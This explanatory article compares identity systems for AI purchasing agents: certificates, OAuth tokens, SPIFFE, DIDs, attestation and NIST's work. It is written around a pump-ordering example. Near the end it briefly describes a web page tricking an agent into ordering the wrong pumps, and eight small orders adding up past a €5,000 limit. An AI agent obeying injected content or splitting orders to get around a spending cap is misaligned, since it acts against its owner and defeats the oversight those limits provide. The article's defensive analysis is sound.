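Websites identify themselves with X.509 certificates. Before issuing one for manufacturer.example, a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain. Usually only the website presents a certificate. When the purchasing agent places an order, it is the visitor, so the supplier has to request a certificate from it too. This arrangement is called mutual TLS.

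The supplier then knows the order came from someone with the key for manufacturer.example. Some authorities also check the company's legal name and registration, so the supplier knows whom to invoice or sue. But any program with the key passes the same check, whether it is the published release, an altered copy or a script the clerk wrote.

A thief can use a stolen key until its certificate expires or the supplier learns that the authority has revoked the certificate. Public web certificates issued since March 2026 may be valid for at most 200 days.

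### OAuth and delegated tokens

With OAuth, a person can give a program limited access to a service without sharing their password. An authorisation server issues the program a token, which the program sends to the service. OpenID Connect adds a signed statement of who logged in.

Many people simply give the agent their own password. *Back to the Future*, the first post in a 2026 series on agent identity from the US standards agency NIST, warns that nobody can then tell the agent's actions from the person's. An API key is no better as proof of identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it.

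A delegated token keeps the clerk and the agent apart. The agent presents its own credential together with the clerk's token, and the server issues a new token that names both. For the pump order, its contents might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
  "sub": "clerk-0412",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" },
  "aud": "https://orders.pumps.example",
  "exp": 1796472300,
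  "cnf": { "jkt": "Kb7xQ2mD..." },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "purchase",
    "max_amount": "5000.00",
    "currency": "EUR"
  }]
}
```

The "sub" field names the clerk, and "act" names the agent acting for the clerk. The token works only at the supplier ("aud") and only until the time in "exp". The "cnf" field contains a fingerprint of the agent's public key. Under a standard called DPoP, the agent signs each request with the matching private key, so a thief who copies the token from a log can't use it. A host with access to the key can still use the token.

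The last field, which uses an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, partly replaces attestation in the pump example. The token contains the €5,000 limit, signed by the manufacturer. The supplier can read this limit and refuse a larger order itself, so it doesn't need to know whether the purchasing program enforces it. If the manufacturer dishonestly signs a higher limit, the supplier can use the signature as evidence in a dispute. But the supplier sees only the orders it receives, so it can't enforce a monthly cap across all of the manufacturer's suppliers.

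To accept the token, the supplier has to trust `login.manufacturer.example`, which normally takes an agreement and some configuration beforehand. Otsuka and colleagues identify two further problems with agents using OAuth.

OAuth usually relies on a person being present to give consent, but an agent may need permission hours later. An extension called CIBA sends the request to the person's phone. That would suit a single large order, such as one for 400 pumps, but not an agent that makes hundreds of small purchases a day. NIST warns in its post that people who get too many requests start to approve them without reading them.

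The other is delegation through several agents. Suppose the purchasing agent passes the task to a sourcing agent, which passes part of it to a freight agent. If Sᵢ is the set of permitted actions after i handovers, each handover should keep the set the same or shrink it:

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂.

No widely deployed token format proves the whole chain. Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions. If one token allows "orders:create" and the next allows "procurement.write", the supplier's software can't determine which is broader.

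### SPIFFE and workload identity

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives names to running programs inside an organisation. The purchasing agent's name could be `spiffe://manufacturer.example/purchasing`. SPIRE, the standard's reference software, issues the credential as follows:

1. The purchasing program asks the SPIRE software on its machine for a credential.
2. SPIRE collects facts about the program from the operating system and the cloud platform, such as its user account and the hash of its container image.
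3. It compares them with the facts that an administrator has registered for that name.
4. If they match, it issues a short-lived certificate or token, called an SVID.

The agent can then open a mutual TLS connection to another program, and nobody has to store a password in a configuration file.

Unlike in remote attestation, the manufacturer's own software checks the image hash on the manufacturer's own machine. This stops another program on the machine from posing as the purchasing agent, but the manufacturer could still register an altered program under the same name, and the supplier would see no difference.

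Mutual TLS also identifies only the program at the other end of the connection. If the order passes through a gateway, the supplier can identify only the gateway. WIMSE, an IETF effort that builds on SPIFFE, adds a token that the original program signs for each request. A related draft, AIMS, would connect the agent's credential to the agent's owner, but Otsuka and colleagues found that its security section was still a placeholder ("TODO Security").

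An April 2026 assessment of ten standards and guidelines for agent identity rated only the SPIFFE and WIMSE pair as ready for production. OAuth, A2A and MCP got a "partial" rating, and SAML, an older login standard built around browser sessions, failed. The payments company Block already runs SPIFFE and WIMSE together with OAuth.

### Code signing and vendors' products

A software publisher can sign release 3.2.0 of the purchasing program and record the signature with Sigstore, a free service that keeps a public log. SLSA, a set of security levels for software builds, lets the publisher state how well it protected the build. Developers have begun to apply both to model training. Code signing lets the supplier check where a file came from, but not whether the agent is running it. Attestation can show what is running, and the publisher can sign the measurement that the supplier uses as its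 reference value.

Large vendors mostly sell tools for managing a company's own agents. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lists agents in the same kind of directory as employees. HashiCorp's Vault stores passwords and keys, and agents that need them can authenticate with SPIFFE credentials. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes an Nvidia platform that combines software controls with optional hardware monitoring.

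Other products help outsiders decide whether to accept an agent. Vouched sells "Know Your Agent" checks modelled on those that banks run on new customers, and HUMAN Security helps websites tell authorised agents from malicious bots. Otsuka and colleagues found that products in this market use incompatible credential formats and rely on different authorities. The supplier's software may therefore not recognise an agent that is in good standing in the manufacturer's directory.

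### The systems side by side

| | Web certificate | OAuth token | SPIFFE | Code signing | Vendor directory | Attested DID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | A domain, sometimes a company | A person and the program acting for them | A running program | A published file | An agent's account | A key held by a measured program |
| Who vouches | A certificate authority | The login server | The program's operator | The publisher | The company using the directory | The chip maker for the measurement, credential issuers for the holder |
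| Evidence about running code | None | None | The operator's own check | None | Usually none for outsiders | A hardware-signed measurement |
| Use between strangers | Yes | After both sides set it up | After both sides set it up | Yes | Rarely | Yes, if the checker trusts the issuers and has a reference value |
| Revocation | The authority's notice, or expiry | Short expiry, or the server's notice | Short expiry | Withdrawn releases, though copies still run | An administrator disables the account | Separate steps for key, credential, release and machine |
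| Link to a legal person | If the authority checked the company | Through an agreement with the token's issuer | Through the operator's records | To the publisher, not the buyer | Through the company's records | Only through a credential |
| Cost | Free to a few hundred dollars a year | Low if a login system exists | Free software, skilled staff | Free or low | Licence fees | A TEE machine and skilled staff, though the DID can be free |
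| Maturity | Decades of use | Widespread for people, partial for agents | In production inside companies | Widespread for software, early for models | New | Mostly drafts and prototypes |

The advantage of an attested DID comes almost entirely from the attestation. A program in a TEE could put the hash of its public key in a quote and then obtain an ordinary web certificate for that key. The supplier would get the same evidence about the running code, with a domain name instead of a DID.

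### Combining them

Several projects now combine these systems. The sample record in TRACE, the proposed standard for action records, has a SPIFFE name in its `subject` field and a TEE measurement in its `runtime` field. The name is only the manufacturer's label for the program, but anyone can check the measurement against a published release. With both, the supplier can match the manufacturer's internal records to a program that the supplier can identify.

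*From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, a presentation by Trzupek, an executive at the large certificate authority DigiCert, shows a confidential virtual machine producing an attestation quote. The system records the quote in Rekor, Sigstore's public log. DigiCert then issues a 90-day certificate containing a hash from the attestation, and finally a key service releases the model's decryption key.

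With this certificate, the supplier can check the machine using much the same software that checks websites. But it has to trust DigiCert's interpretation of the attestation quote, which could be almost 90 days old. For an order of 400 pumps on credit, the supplier should also ask for a new quote.

DigiCert also proposes an "AI Agent Passport", a signed file that an agent receives together with its SPIFFE credential. It has four parts:

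- **Identity:** the SPIFFE name, the owner and the organisation that issued the name.
- **Policy:** what the agent may do, which agents it may deal with, the most sensitive data it may handle, and a "kill flag" for shutting it down.
- **Lineage:** the model's origin, the chain of delegation and evidence about the software's suppliers.
- **Ownership:** restrictions on handling data and references to the company's rules.

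The lineage part includes the receipt from the public log, so the agent can show a new business partner that its machine once passed a check, but the receipt doesn't prove the machine's current state. A passport is also easy to copy, so the supplier has to confirm that the sender holds the key for the SPIFFE name inside it.

DigiCert has contributed the specification to NIST. The company sells certificates and attestation checks, so it would benefit if the design were widely adopted. Trzupek acknowledges that important pieces are missing, including a standard way to publish reference values for model weights.

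### What NIST has decided so far

NIST has not yet chosen among these approaches. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked for comments in a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Its questions include whether an agent's identity should depend on particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, how to enforce that, and whether the details attached to an identity should be permanent or change with each task.

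The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's programme entry for a conference session on the project. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, responded to a separate NIST request for information about securing AI agents. It warned of a gap between what people expect of identity systems for agents and what companies have installed.

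According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the paper proposes a demonstration in enterprise settings using products already on the market. NIST would then publish a practical guide. Enterprise settings are a sensible place to start, but managing a company's own agents is easier than what a supplier has to do, which is judge agents from someone it doesn't know.

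NIST's August post likewise recommends OAuth and SPIFFE for companies and describes consumer uses as harder. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series, followed in October.

The project is still at an early stage and has not yet produced official instructions that a supplier could use to check an outside agent. NIST has published a summary of the comments and opened an online collection of resources, and it now takes feedback continuously instead of by a deadline. The NCCoE's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI".

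### Does the agent need a DID?

The main argument for DIDs is that two companies can use them without sharing a login system. Suppose 200 manufacturers buy from 50 suppliers. If each manufacturer has to connect its login system to each supplier's, they need 10,000 connections. With DIDs, each of the 250 companies sets up its own identifier once, and any other company can look it up.

The web's certificate system also offers the same advantage, because most computers already trust the same authorities. DIDs still need authorities. Otsuka and colleagues point out that somebody has to run the registries of DID methods and the lists of trusted issuers and revoked credentials.

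Portability is a better argument for DIDs. If an agent's identity is an account in one vendor's directory, the manufacturer may lose that identity and any reputation attached to it when changing vendors. A DID can stay the same. But a manufacturer that has its own domain name can also keep it, along with its web certificates and SPIFFE names, when changing cloud companies. A DID that doesn't depend on a domain has an advantage mainly when the domain itself changes, for example after a merger.

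Critics object that did:web, one of the easiest methods to use, depends on the domain name system. Web certificates have the same weakness, so did:web is no more secure than the system it is supposed to improve on. Attestation doesn't solve this problem, because someone who hijacks the manufacturer's domain can run the published purchasing program in their own TEE and list its key in the DID document. A supplier that has dealt with the manufacturer before can at least notice that the key has changed.

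Anyone can create thousands of DIDs, just as they can create email addresses or, for a small fee, domain names. A DID without credentials should not make anyone trust its holder, so a supplier that requires an insurer's credential is not harmed when a fraudster creates more DIDs. Mass creation of DIDs is still a problem for open rating systems, which count identifiers instead of checking who vouches for them.

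Suppliers also have to trust the issuers of those credentials, just as they trust certificate authorities, but they can choose an issuer with money at stake. A credit insurer, unlike a certificate authority, compensates the supplier if the manufacturer doesn't pay for the pumps. This is an argument for credentials more than for DIDs, because the insurer could sign the same statement about a domain name.

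The hardest objection to answer is that few companies use DIDs for agents. In a public comment on NIST's concept paper, astral100 (2026) offers the AT Protocol, the system behind the social network Bluesky, as a working example. The protocol gives every account a DID, so it is good evidence that DIDs can work on a large open network, though a Bluesky account doesn't need a TEE or a credit insurer. Otsuka and colleagues list newer projects for agents, including a product from Indicio that issues credentials to them and a draft DID method called did:trail. These projects show that developers are interested, but they don't show whether suppliers accept the results.

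On balance, the DID is the easiest part of the design to replace. A manufacturer with a stable domain could use a certificate instead and lose little. A DID is easier to justify for agents that move between operators or belong to a group with no common domain.

### Can a chip stop someone from creating a thousand agents?

Some designers want to make identities expensive by tying each one to a physical device. Drake (2026) proposes this in *Agent Identity Registry System*, a draft for the IETF. An agent enrols by proving that it can use a security chip, such as a TPM or the chip in a USB security key. Each chip-backed identity needs its own chip, because the registry stores the chip's fingerprint and does not enrol the same chip under a second identity, even if the first is no longer in use.

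The draft sorts agents into five tiers.

| Tier | What backs the identity | Resistance to mass creation |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A physical TPM | Highest |
| Portable | A smart card or USB security key | High |
| Enclave | A secure area of a processor, such as Intel SGX | Medium |
| Virtual | A TPM imitated by cloud software | Medium, and none against whoever runs that software |
| Declared | An ordinary software key | Lowest |

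This could greatly reduce fake ratings. If a security key costs €50, creating a thousand fake reviewers costs €50,000, while the manipulations that Xiong and colleagues found on blockchains typically cost a few cents. It does much less against credit fraud. A buyer who orders four pumps and never pays gains €360, enough to buy seven more keys. A €50 key deters only fraud that earns less than €50 per identity, so the supplier still needs an insurer or a deposit.

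A fraudster can also get more identities by using several registries. Under the draft, any organisation with a domain can run a registry, and the same chip may enrol once in each. With k chips and m registries, a fraudster can get k × m identities, so 10 chips and 30 registries give 300. Drake proposes a worldwide index to compare chip fingerprints across registries. Suppliers wouldn't see the fingerprints themselves, and the organisation that would oversee the index doesn't exist yet. The index would also be the kind of central authority that DIDs are meant to avoid. Drake accepts this and compares the index to the root of the domain name system.

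Cheap or small agents may have no chip. The draft lets them join at the "declared" tier and earn trust through good behaviour, and says an established agent at that tier may deserve more trust than a new one with a TPM. This is reasonable, but fake agents can enter the same way at no cost unless suppliers ignore or limit newcomers without hardware.

Permanent records create problems for honest users as well. Someone who buys a second-hand server can't enrol its TPM under a new name in the same registry, because that would erase the previous owner's bad record. An agent's purchases can also reveal its owner's plans, for example if suppliers compare its orders for titanium tubing. This is a reason to let machines use pseudonyms, although Drake argues that the reasons for letting people use them don't apply to machines. The draft partly addresses this problem by letting an agent prove its tier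 without revealing its name.

Most importantly for the pump order, the registry identifies a device, not the program using it. The host can have the chip sign anything. Drake treats malicious software on the agent's own machine as out of scope and recommends combining the registry with attestation. A TPM can also provide some of the attestation evidence.

The system has had little use so far. Drake's company, 1id.com, reported more than 20 test identities in May 2026. It also runs the two services that accept them, an email provider with 309 accounts and a chat platform for agents. This version of the draft expired in November 2026.

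### What both kinds of system lack

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that neither conventional identity systems nor hardware attestation can show whether an agent is acting on its owner's intentions. If a web page tricks the purchasing agent into ordering the wrong pumps, the agent's OAuth token and attestation quote both remain valid.

Tools add to the problem because an agent that has logged in to an MCP server can usually use every tool there. If one server offers both a price search and an ordering function, an agent that needs only prices can also place orders. The call to the ordering function doesn't refer to the approval that justified it, so an investigator can't easily trace the order back to the clerk.

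A series of permitted actions can also add up to something nobody approved, as with the eight small orders that together got around the €5,000 limit. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), which classifies the risks that arise when AI systems hold identities, stresses that companies approve access one grant at a time.

Both kinds of system are also vulnerable to copying. The manufacturer can start a hundred copies of the purchasing program in a hundred TEEs, and each will produce a genuine attestation quote. It can do the same with SPIFFE, which is designed to name large numbers of identical programs. A supplier that offers each new agent a free sample therefore needs a credential that identifies the company, because proof of the program doesn't show that all hundred copies belong to one buyer.

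Many companies don't know what their own agents are doing. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which companies were 82% confident that they could govern their agents, but on average monitored or secured only 47.1% of them. 24.4% had full visibility of messages between agents. The survey came from Gravitee, which sells software for managing such connections, so its figures may overstate the problem.

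If a company blocks every agent without an official credential, employees may run theirs through personal accounts that nobody monitors. Between companies, strict rules can favour large firms, because a small workshop with an honest purchasing agent may have nobody who can set up SPIFFE, a TEE or a DID. Otsuka and colleagues suggest demanding strong proof only for high-risk actions, which in the pump trade would mean large orders on credit.

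### Inside one company, between partners and among strangers

**A company's own agents** rarely need DIDs. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent requests stock figures from its warehouse agent, the company already controls both. SPIFFE can identify the programs, and OAuth tokens can show which employee each one acts for. A TEE is worth adding if the company doesn't trust its cloud provider with the data. The company could configure SPIRE to issue a credential only after checking the TEE's quote.

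**Companies with a contract** can exchange keys and the addresses of their login servers when they sign it. For repeat orders, the manufacturer can agree to pay for anything that comes with a valid token and stays within the token's limit. The supplier then doesn't need to inspect the purchasing program. An attestation quote is useful when one partner worries about what the other's software does with its information. For example, a supplier that sends confidential pump designs may want proof that the agent runs code that deletes them after use. A reader of NIST's August post, from the security company Hushmesh, argued that with ordinary credentials each partner depends on the other's administrators and key management. Attestation can reduce that dependence, though the partners may find it cheaper to write penalties into the contract.

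**Strangers** should provide different evidence for different risks. If a company wants to buy pumps on credit, the supplier should start by asking for a certificate or DID and an insurer's credential that names the same company. The supplier needs the full check, including a custody endorsement, only if it also relies on the program's behaviour. Private customers are harder to identify because they have no company domain or login server. NIST reports that FIDO, an industry group developing replacements for passwords, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but the work is at an early stage. Until those credentials are ready, the supplier can ask a homeowner's agent to pay in advance.

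An attested key is most useful when strangers have to rely on an agent whose operator has a reason to cheat, such as an arbitrator run by one side's business partner or a fund managed by one of its members. A certificate or token from that operator would help little, because the operator could sign a false ruling or trade as easily as a true one.
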